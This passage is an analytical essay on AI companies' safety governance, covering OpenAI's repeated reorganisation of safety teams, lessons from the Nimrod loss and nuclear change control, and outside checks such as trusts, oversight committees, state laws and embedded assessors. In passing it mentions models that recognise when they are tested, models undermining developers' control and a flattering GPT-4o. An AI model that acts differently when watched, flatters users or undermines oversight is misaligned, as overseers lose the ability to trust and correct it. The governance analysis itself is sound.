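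Robinson's comparison has limits. The aviation and nuclear industries also learned much of what they know from accidents, and their engineers can predict how their machines will behave far better than anyone can predict how an AI model will. Releasing a model gradually also reveals faults that tests miss, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed. Robinson's job may also have influenced his view, because the person who oversees the safety report works at the end of the schedule, where all the earlier delays accumulate, though that is also the best place to see them.

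A minimum gap between launches is a fairly simple remedy for part of Robinson's complaint. For example, a company could make it a rule not to begin final tests of a new model until its testers have had ten working days to fix the faults they noted during the previous round. Customers would wait longer, and a rival without the rule would gain some time. Robinson's larger demand is for a new science that can establish whether a model will act safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger systems. That is hard to schedule because nobody knows how long the research will take.

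## Carrying safety duties through a reorganisation

The research that Robinson wants could take many years, but AI companies often disband or reorganise their safety teams sooner than that. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months, and a later team, Mission Alignment, lasted sixteen. Safety duties therefore pass from one group to another fairly often, and some can get lost in the handover even if the company keeps all its staff.

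### What goes missing when everyone keeps their job

Suppose a company splits a safety team of eight among three product teams and tells each person to carry on with safety work. Some of the team's duties may still end that week because nobody had written them down. For example, one member might have read customers' complaints every Monday to look for new kinds of misuse. The new managers can't assign this task if they don't know about it.

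A reorganisation may also separate a safety test from the staff who know how to interpret it. A low score on a test of hacking skill can mean that the model lacks the skill or that the test software has broken. Somebody who has run the test twenty times can often tell which. If that person moves to another team, whoever runs the test next may not know whom to ask, or may not realise that a low score needs checking.

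People who work together can notice that a weak safeguard and a surprisingly high test score concern the same sort of attack. If a reorganisation moves one of them to the chatbot and another to the coding tool, each sees only one of the two. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in the weeks before the company discovered the Hugging Face breach.

Splitting up a safety team also weakens its members' standing to object. The head of the team can tell the chief executive that the team opposes a launch, but after the split the same person would be one engineer disagreeing with their own manager.

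A reorganisation can be worth these losses, for instance if it brings testers closer to the engineers or settles who is responsible for what. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes this point in its guidance for hazardous industries, *Organisational change and major accident hazards*. But HSE also warns there that companies often analyse changes to their structure less thoroughly than changes to their plant, sometimes with fatal results.

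### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The fullest investigation of such a case is the UK's Nimrod Review. On 2 September 2006, the RAF surveillance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The dangerous layout dated from design changes decades earlier, so the recent reorganisations had not created it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, had to explain why nobody had found the hazard.

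In 2004 and 2005 a contractor prepared the Nimrod's safety case, a documented argument that the aircraft was safe enough to fly. This gave the Ministry of Defence a good opportunity to find risks. In a later speech, which the Judiciary of England and Wales published as *Piper 25 Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave described the result as "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe". The safety case missed obvious risks, and the ministry's Nimrod team failed to catch the omissions.

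That team had a lot of other work. According to the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a 1998 defence review began years of restructuring, largely to save money. The logistics organisation that supported the aircraft had to cut its output costs by 20% by 2005/06. Haddon-Cave lists ten initiatives that followed the 1998 review and ten more from 2002 onwards, including a programme to cut staff by 20 to 40%.

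Meanwhile, the ministry dismantled parts of its system for keeping aircraft fit to fly. It abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits. The Inspectorate of Flight Safety also ceased to exist. In July 1998 a team working for that inspectorate had warned that the Nimrod force was short of people and experience, and that it needed "highly attentive" management. Officials dismissed the warning as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

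George Baber, the officer in charge of the Nimrod team, had to deliver savings, carry out the reforms and support operations in two wars. He also had to keep the old aircraft flying past their planned retirement because the replacement was late. The ministry then removed the tier of senior officers directly above him from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness, and he told the review that he had felt "abandoned". The savings had targets and dates, but nobody could easily measure how carefully Baber read a safety case. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that the work that is harder to measure will suffer.

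Haddon-Cave concluded that these pressures were a significant cause of the loss and partly explained, but did not excuse, the failures of Baber and a colleague. The effect of the reorganisations is hard to separate from that of the budget cuts, the wars and the age of the aircraft, because they all came at once. People had also overlooked the fault for decades before 1998, so a more settled ministry might have missed it too. The strongest case for blaming the reorganisations concerns oversight, because the ministry removed people who might have challenged a poor safety case just as it came to depend on one.

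Haddon-Cave noted in a statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009) that the government accepted 80 of its 84 recommendations. The government created an independent authority for military airworthiness and a new system of duty holders, named people responsible for the safety of particular aircraft. The minister also announced changes to how the ministry deals with industry, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009).

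### Microsoft, Twitter and Meta

No investigator has examined the break-up of an AI safety team in comparable detail. Outsiders know about these break-ups mostly from press reports, former staff and short company statements.

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles, once had about 30 people. A reorganisation in October 2022 moved most of them elsewhere, leaving about seven. The newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023 as part of wider job cuts. Microsoft said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams, and it kept a central Office of Responsible AI, which set the rules. But a former member of the team told Platformer that product staff had often not known how the office's principles applied to their work until the team showed them. The reorganisation had kept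 most of the team employed, but it left a small group that was much easier to close.

In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off about half its staff, including nearly all of the team that studied the harms of its algorithms. Musk said there was no choice because the company was losing more than $4 million a day. A year later, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Meta said that it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the change would help it meet future needs.

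These teams worked mainly on fairness, transparency and other harms of existing products. OpenAI's reorganisations also affected people who worked on catastrophic risks.

### OpenAI's teams from 2024 to 2026

TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* traces most of the changes up to July 2026. The table adds the explanations OpenAI gave at the time.

| Date | Change | OpenAI's explanation |
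|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | It dissolved Superalignment after both leaders resigned. | It would integrate the work more deeply across its research. |
| October 2024 | It distributed the AGI Readiness team among other teams when the head, Miles Brundage, resigned. | It supported Brundage's decision to pursue policy research outside the industry. |
| February 2026 | It closed Mission Alignment and made the leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". | This was a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company. |
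| July 2026 | It put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety. | Safety staff would have an earlier and more direct role in decisions. |

After the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left, co-founder John Schulman took over the alignment work. He stayed for three months, less time than many research projects take, before moving to Anthropic.

People who remain after a reorganisation may also find it harder to speak openly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI (AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of work). He thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

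*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) describes how the AGI Readiness team worked on policies to help both OpenAI and society prepare for AGI. Brundage left because he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and OpenAI offered to support his later work, so the departure seems to have been fairly amicable. But a duty can disappear as easily after a friendly resignation as after a hostile one, and OpenAI did not keep a team whose main job was to judge whether the company was ready.

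Mission Alignment's main job was to explain the company's mission to staff and the public, although TNW calls it the successor to Superalignment. Closing Mission Alignment probably affected model testing less than the later changes did.

In the July 2026 merger, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should be part of developing new models, which is the usual argument for embedding safety staff. Critics replied that safety staff who report to the head of research have less power to delay a product. Both could be right, because embedded safety staff may hear about a launch earlier and still be less able to stop it.

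### The dispute over Preparedness

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The company reportedly described this as streamlining before its stock exchange listing.

OpenAI denied disbanding its preparedness team and said that its research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for self-improving AI all reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) corrected an earlier article and reported that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Scandinaro had led it for about five months and moved to studying the implications of self-improving AI.

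The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. As TNW points out, nobody disputes that senior people in existing teams now handle the separate risks. The disagreement is about whether these people still form a team. They share a head, Jain, which is some evidence that they do, but Jain is also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety systems. It would help to know whether anybody compares the risks full-time, and who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

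OpenAI's preparedness work clearly continued after the reported change. Soon afterwards, the company raised the alarm about Astra and slowed the model's development. This is weaker evidence that the new arrangement will last, because the company may have planned its tests of Astra under the old one and has not said who decided to slow development.

The number of changes at once is also a concern. Within about a month, the company changed the head of safety, the reporting line above that post and the head of preparedness. During the same month, it discovered the Hugging Face breach and began investigating it.

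### Programmes that survived or grew

Google's main AI safety research group grew during a large merger, in which Google combined its two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, as Google DeepMind in April 2023. In early 2024 Google DeepMind brought its safety researchers into one organisation and added a team for the risks of AGI. The researchers working on those risks wrote in August 2024 that their group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% so far that year, nearly doubling in total. The group had years of work behind it and the support of a DeepMind co-founder, Shane Legg, who had worried about these risks since before the company existed. The reorganisation also put the researchers under one leader, whereas OpenAI had divided its teams' work among other groups.

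METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also did theoretical research, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. The staff kept their leader, Beth Barnes, and continued the same kind of work. Because they moved as a group, nobody had to reconstruct their methods from old documents.

Britain's public evaluator started as a taskforce in 2023 and has lasted through three names and a change of government. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on security and stop working on bias and freedom of speech. Its tests of dangerous abilities were probably protected because they fitted the government's interest in national security. An organisation can therefore survive a reorganisation but lose some of its duties, so anyone checking should look at the duties.

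Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI when it closed its Ethics and Society team. The office wrote the company's rules and reviewed sensitive uses of AI, so closing it would have left other departments without decisions they needed. The Ethics and Society team mostly gave help that managers could more easily do without.

These cases suggest keeping safety staff together under their own leader and making other departments depend on their work. The evidence is thin, because a company that values safety is more likely to do both and might have protected the team anyway.

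### How hazardous industries manage the change

In 1992 a fire at Hickson & Welch, a chemical company in Castleford, killed five employees during cleaning of a vessel that contained unstable sludge. The company had recently reorganised, and the team leaders who organised the cleaning were inexperienced and reported to an overworked area manager. The Health and Safety Executive uses this accident to explain why companies should plan a change of structure, assess its risks and monitor the result, as they would for a change to the plant.

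Nuclear operators in Britain have a legal duty to control reorganisations. Condition 36 of their licence, reproduced in *LC 36* from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), also requires them to maintain enough money and staff to operate safely. ONR can order an operator to halt a reorganisation, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to resume it. An AI company could give its board's safety committee a similar power.

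An operator needs a record of its existing organisation before it can judge a change. The nuclear industry calls this record the baseline. It lists the posts and roles that affect safety, how many people they need and what those people must be able to do. *Nuclear Baselines and Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a guide from the industry's safety directors, advises operators to describe a fully capable organisation rather than the smallest number of people who could keep the plant safe for a short time. The guide also warns against listing everybody. Canteen staff, for example, feed the people who do safety work, but giving their posts full scrutiny would take attention away from more important ones.

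Next, the company decides how thoroughly to examine the change. It assumes that any reorganisation could affect safety unless somebody can justify treating it as harmless. ONR expects operators to grade a change by the damage it could do if they planned or carried it out badly, without counting the precautions they intend to take. An operator needs ONR's agreement for a change in the highest category and must give ONR at least 20 working days' notice of a change in the second-highest. It records less serious changes in a register that inspectors can sample.

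Managers could avoid this scrutiny by dividing one big change into several small ones, which ONR calls "salami slicing". Operators must therefore consider related changes together. A reviewer following this rule at OpenAI would have assessed the July 2026 changes as one reorganisation, even if each had a good reason of its own.

The company starts by listing everything the affected people do, including paperwork, emergency roles and informal tasks. It asks the staff, because managers often don't know how the work gets done. It then matches each item to an owner in the new organisation and looks for any without one. HSE calls this mapping. It also recommends testing the new structure against realistic emergencies, because an arrangement that works on a normal day may fail when two people are ill and an alarm goes off.

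Each new owner of a safety duty must have the skill and time to carry it out. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) warns that it is not enough to show that somebody covers every role. Operators also have to allow for leave, training, illness and the person's other work. Suppose a quarter has 62 working days and a tester is available for 75% of them, or about 46 days. If other work already takes 30 of those days, about 16 remain. If a manager then assigns this person a safety duty that takes 40 days, the duty will have an owner on the organisation chart, but most of the work won't get done.

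HSE advises companies to move in stages, provide cover during training and avoid reducing staff until the necessary preparations are complete. Even a reorganisation meant to save work usually adds to it at first. Organisations that test AI models can follow this advice by running the old and new testing arrangements in parallel on at least one model. If the results differ, the old team is still there to help find out why.

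Before reorganising, the company should decide what will show that the new arrangement is ready and what would make it reverse the change. Otherwise, managers who have announced the reorganisation will be tempted to explain away bad results. HSE suggests measuring performance before the change begins, to provide a baseline for comparison. A chemical plant might track overtime and overdue maintenance, while an AI company could track late evaluations, unanswered alerts and the time between a warning and a decision.

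The review comes later because some effects take six months to a year to appear. It should have a date, a senior person in charge and preferably an independent reviewer. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, produced after Nimrod, is a useful model. It sets each recommendation beside the minister's response, a 2012 progress report and the panel's own comments. The Ministry of Defence's procedure for reorganisations, *Organisational Change* (2020), follows HSE's guidance closely and requires senior managers to show their commitment to safety "from the very beginning".

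The procedure is based mainly on lessons from accidents and inspections, not on comparisons between companies that did and didn't use it. It can also turn into paperwork, as the Nimrod safety case did. And an AI company may change its structure more often than a nuclear plant does, so it could find four weeks' notice for every new reporting line impractical. Grading the changes partly solves this, because replacing one qualified tester with another needs very little analysis, and the full four weeks can be kept for changes such as closing a team that can stop a launch.

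### A worked handover

A hypothetical central team of eight has four duties. It writes threat models, which describe step by step how somebody could use an AI model to cause harm. It runs capability tests to find out whether the model could help with those steps, advises product teams on safeguards, and responds to incidents. Together these duties take 370 working days a quarter. The team has 372 available, so it has almost no slack.

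The company wants the testers and advisers to work inside other teams while still reporting to the head of safety. It first plans to assign two people to threat models, three to tests and three to advice, and to give incident response to the security department. When it checks the workload, it finds that three testers can provide about 140 days, but the tests take 180. It therefore moves one adviser to testing, which gives the testers 186 days and leaves the two remaining advisers with 93 days for 90 days of work.

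| Duty and days a quarter | What to record before the move | New owner | Ready when | Reverse the change if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models: 60 | Attacks the team ruled out, and why; outside experts it consults | Head of threat research, with two staff in the central team | The new owner updates one model and its former author finds no serious gap | An update is more than 30 days late |
| Capability tests: 180 | Odd results that usually mean a test has broken | Head of testing, with four staff embedded in the training team | Old and new arrangements reach the same finding on one AI model | The new testers miss an ability that reviewers know is present |
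| Advice on safeguards: 90 | Past advice, whether managers followed it, and what happened | Head of safeguards, with two staff embedded in the product teams | The advisers find the known faults in two past launches | A launch goes ahead without written advice or a waiver |
| Incident response: 40 | Whom to ring at night; who can stop a run | Head of security, with a named deputy | Staff stop a practice run within 30 minutes at night | Staff miss that limit in a drill or a real incident |

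The figures are invented, and a company would need to adjust the conditions to its own risks. It must also be able to reverse the change when a condition is met. It can't restore the old arrangement in a week if the old team's tools and access rights are gone, so it should keep them for at least six months and let the original staff return to the duty temporarily.

Running the old and new arrangements in parallel takes a lot of staff time. Two of the four testers could move first and test the next model under the new arrangement while the other two test it under the old one. With half the usual number on each side, the work would take about twice as long. The company would have to borrow testers, choose a quiet period or delay a launch, and if it could do none of these, it would need to postpone the reorganisation.

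The table still leaves out the overall view, which the old team kept but never listed as a duty. An incident may reveal a new kind of attack, which should lead to a new threat model, then a new test and perhaps a new safeguard. Four owners could each do their part without passing on what they learned. The two people working on threat models have about 33 spare days a quarter, so the company could make one of them responsible for following each finding through all four teams. The head of safety would resolve disagreements and report directly to the board.

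The company also has to reassign the right to object. If the old team could hold a release for ten days, the company should write down who has that power now and tell the product managers. A promise that safety staff will "remain involved" is too vague to replace this.

### Which reorganisations would pass

The move to embedded staff in this example would pass, provided the new arrangement met its conditions and the head of safety still decided the testers' pay and work. It would fail if the new managers could use half of the testers' time for product development. The four testers would then have 93 days for 180 days of tests, even though the company had kept all four and the organisation chart looked the same.

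Merging two safety teams under one head would usually be acceptable, and could save time if both maintain the same software. But the company should find out whether any work that looks duplicated is an independent check. If one team designs a safeguard and the other tries to break it, combining their posts would remove that check.

OpenAI's merger of safety and research could preserve safety duties if Jain or a successor has protected staff, direct access to the board and clear power to delay a launch. The company has not published enough to show whether this is the case. The new arrangement for Preparedness could also preserve these duties, but only if someone has time to compare the different risks and someone has authority to declare that a threshold has been crossed.

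OpenAI's break-up of its Superalignment team would have failed a nuclear-style review of organisational change unless the company had first assigned lasting responsibility for the team's research and protected its computing power. A company can't prevent two leaders from resigning, but it can name deputies beforehand and keep the team together while it looks for replacements. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation suggests treating an absence of more than four weeks as long-term, and the nuclear industry's guide advises operators to assess the effects of such an absence if they leave the post empty.

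Reorganisations that favour safety also need checking for duties left behind. When Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff towards safety projects in November 2026, some of them may have had duties in their old teams, such as investigating strange behaviour during training, that somebody else had to take over. Mapping those duties would take a few days and need not delay the rest of the move.

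Twitter's layoffs would fail almost every step, because a company can't transfer the duties of half its staff in a week. A business that is running out of money may have no time for a careful handover, but it can still reduce the activity that made the duty necessary. Nuclear operators work out the minimum staff they need to shut a plant down and keep it safe. An AI company could likewise set a minimum number of testers, and stop training or releasing its most capable models whenever it had fewer.

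## Making the company answerable to people outside its management

A rule that training must stop when there are too few testers lasts only as long as managers want to keep it. In 2018, after about 4,000 employees objected to a Pentagon contract, Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025 and explained the change in a blog post, but it did not need anyone else's consent.

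A company can make a promise harder to drop by giving some power over it to people who don't answer to its managers, such as trustees, regulators or outside assessors. A good test of such an arrangement is whether it would still work if the chief executive, the budget and the organisation chart all changed. The chemical industry's experience suggests that a lot can go wrong without such an arrangement.

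### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. During the 1990s, members mostly reported on their own progress, and the association had no record of expelling companies that fell short.

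King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government pollution records for more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996 to examine whether the programme worked. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers beforehand, and after joining they improved more slowly than companies that stayed out. King and Lenox concluded that members could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it required, because nobody punished them for failing to do it.

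Later research complicates this. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed plants up to 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, but in a companion study they estimated that it cut accidents by more than two-thirds. Both estimates depend on assumptions about what members would have done had they not joined, so I trust their direction more than their size. The results possibly differ because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, self-policing works best where the company already has a reason to take care.

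From the mid-2000s the association required outside auditors to certify its members' management systems. The effect of certification is hard to isolate because members had to comply at about the same time. The nearest comparison is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside audits. Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that American plants certified under it reduced their emissions more than other plants did. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes and found that those without real sanctions tended to attract heavier polluters, whereas one that had expelled members did not. Outside checks seem to help, especially when someone can act on the results.

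### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lets a small group of people with no shares in the company choose some of its directors. The trustees pick their own successors. At first they could elect one director out of five, and the plan was for their share to grow to a majority. They have used the power several times, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board.

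Directors can dismiss a chief executive, so the trustees could in principle replace managers who broke the company's safety promises. But that is a drastic and indirect way to deal with one bad risk assessment. Since late April 2026, Anthropic's policy has given the trustees a smaller, more practical power to require an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. The company also needs their approval for its choice of reviewers.

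Unless the trustees request one, the policy requires a full outside review only for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models. Anthropic says its newest release is not one of these models, so a request from the trustees may be the only thing that compels a review. That review can be private, though, and there is no public record that the trustees have requested one.

The board and the trustees must also both approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose risks anyway. The trustees have less say over the policy itself, because the board only has to consult them before changing it. Managers could therefore propose removing the trustees' right to request reviews, and the board could agree even if the trustees objected. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

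### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release directly. The board created it in May 2024, shortly after the leaders of the Superalignment team resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member until that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that may pursue a mission as well as profit. A charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controlled the business, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California had to be satisfied with the terms. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation rather than to the company. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release. Its chair may attend the company's board meetings but can't be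 a director of the company. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

In many safety frameworks, managers can avoid outside review by deciding that a model is just below a threshold. These terms prevent that because the committee can act on its own judgement. The committee has never publicly used this power to halt a release, and OpenAI attributed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra to its own safety staff. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the agreement, so the two bodies are less separate than they look.

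Legal power isn't enough, as an earlier OpenAI board found out in November 2023 when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. The board had given staff and investors very little explanation. A committee that halts a launch will be in a stronger position if it can point to a failed test and a rule that everyone already knew.

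### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. It covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company may change its framework, but it must publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework.

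New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of the 15 days that California normally allows. The European Union's code of practice is more detailed. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show in another way that it meets the safety duties in the EU's AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
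|---|---|---|---|
| Following the framework | Required | Required | Required of signatories |
| Assigning responsibility | The company describes its internal governance | Similar to California | Separate duties for oversight, managing the risk, monitoring and internal checks |
| Resources | No specific duty | No specific duty | Enough people, money, computing power and information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
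| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The European duty on resources comes closest to the protected budgets discussed earlier, but what counts as "enough" is open to dispute. A regulator could more easily act on a company's own specific promise, such as 40 filled posts, if the company had put it in the framework.

The first well-known complaint under SB 53 concerned a promise of this kind. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model's cyberattack capability as High. The group said that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could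 also work by itself over long periods, that it had no evidence the model could, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

Before 2026, this would have been a dispute between a company and its critics, and the company could have ended it by clarifying its own text. Now a public official can decide what the text meant on the day of the release. This change matters even though a $1 million fine would be negligible for a company that planned to spend $50 billion on computing power in a year. The publicity and legal costs probably deter more than the fine does.

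Laws can also change. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But a company's new chief executive can't repeal a statute, and a company that wants one repealed has to argue for that publicly.

### Letting assessors into the building

External assessors, outside organisations that a company lets check its models or safety practices, used to see little besides a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing such a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, and that much of the risk depends on whether the company's monitors cover everything the model does. Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Assessors therefore want to work inside the company, with access to training records and staff.

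Anthropic went furthest in this direction. In September 2026 Amodei promised assessors "ongoing, employee-like access", and on 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto, though it can redact information in a few categories agreed beforehand, such as customers' data and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

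The first result came from work that began before this announcement, and its terms gave Anthropic more control. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models. METR says Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the resulting report. Anthropic redacted heavily to remove material that it said could help other developers move faster.

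METR's access was still useful to the public, who would not otherwise have known that the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report differed in tone. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version that the acceleration was below a factor of 2, and that it called a higher figure plausible.

Altman had also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with a limited task. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will check how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are. Goodfire, which studies the internal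 workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Two of these organisations have published fairly detailed terms, which differ from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data, records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
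| What the company can remove | Information in narrow categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Any non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
| What the assessor can say about it | Whether each redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

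Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the pilot does not give assessors employee-like access. OpenAI approves each assessor and decides whether to grant requests to see more. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it takes no payment. Its full report goes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so directors will see the results on internal models even though the public won't. Reporting to the committee is probably the best feature of the deal, because the committee can halt a release and will get evidence that hasn't passed through management.

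Conversations with staff are the most restricted part of the assessment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

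Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitors were off for a week. Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip, but the engineer may worry that a request for confirmation will let managers work out who talked.

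Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. OpenAI did not mention that stronger promise and instead linked the programme to a White House accord under which companies had agreed to work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz accepts that the pilot may lead to something better, and Transluce says both sides intend a broader assessment in early 2027. Still, within about two months of promising to let outsiders check their commitments, managers had delivered a smaller version of that promise too.

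Companies have good reasons for some restrictions. An assessor with a copy of a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is standard practice for software flaws, where early publication helps attackers. The delay needs a limit, such as 90 days, or a company could hold up an embarrassing report by never finishing the repair.

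### Staff who speak up

Employees see more than any visiting assessor, but managers have more power over employees than over assessors. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff choose between signing a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risking shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to allow criticism and to create anonymous ways of reporting concerns to directors and regulators. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because they mainly protect people who report crimes, while much of the danger from AI comes from legal conduct.

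SB 53 partly fills that gap. It protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken a law. They can report the danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and inform directors every quarter. But these protections cover only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices such a danger would mostly have to rely on California's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. In the EU, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

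Anthropic's policy goes further than the law in some respects. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use agreements that stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. In March 2026, it published a revised procedure that also lets people ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is sensible because many people notice something odd long before they are sure enough to accuse anyone. The employees who see the unredacted Risk Reports can also object if the public version is misleading. The company hasn't published figures on how many reports it has received or what came of them.

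Staff have the most influence when many of them act together and the company can't easily replace them. Google let its Pentagon contract lapse after employees petitioned against it in 2018. The letter OpenAI employees signed in November 2023 was even more effective, but it restored a chief executive whom the board had tried to remove. Employees usually want their company to succeed, and many own shares in it, so collective pressure won't necessarily favour caution.

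A resignation can draw attention to a problem, as Robinson's did in October 2026. But a person can resign only once, and doing so leaves the company with one fewer sceptic. If the people most worried about safety keep leaving, managers will hear fewer objections each year and may take this as a sign that things are improving.

### After the chief executive, the budget and the chart have changed

Suppose a new chief executive arrives, cuts the safety budget by a third and rearranges every team. The arrangements would hold up quite differently:

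| Arrangement | What would remain | What could be lost | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Trust | Its votes for directors | Good briefings, if the people who gave them have gone | A large majority of shareholders |
| OpenAI's committee | Its power to halt a release | Staff who bring it bad news | The Foundation, after notice to the attorneys general |
| State and EU law | The duty to follow the published framework | Strict promises, if the company rewrites the framework | Legislators and courts |
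| METR at Anthropic | What METR has already published | Access, or the goodwill that makes it useful | Anthropic |
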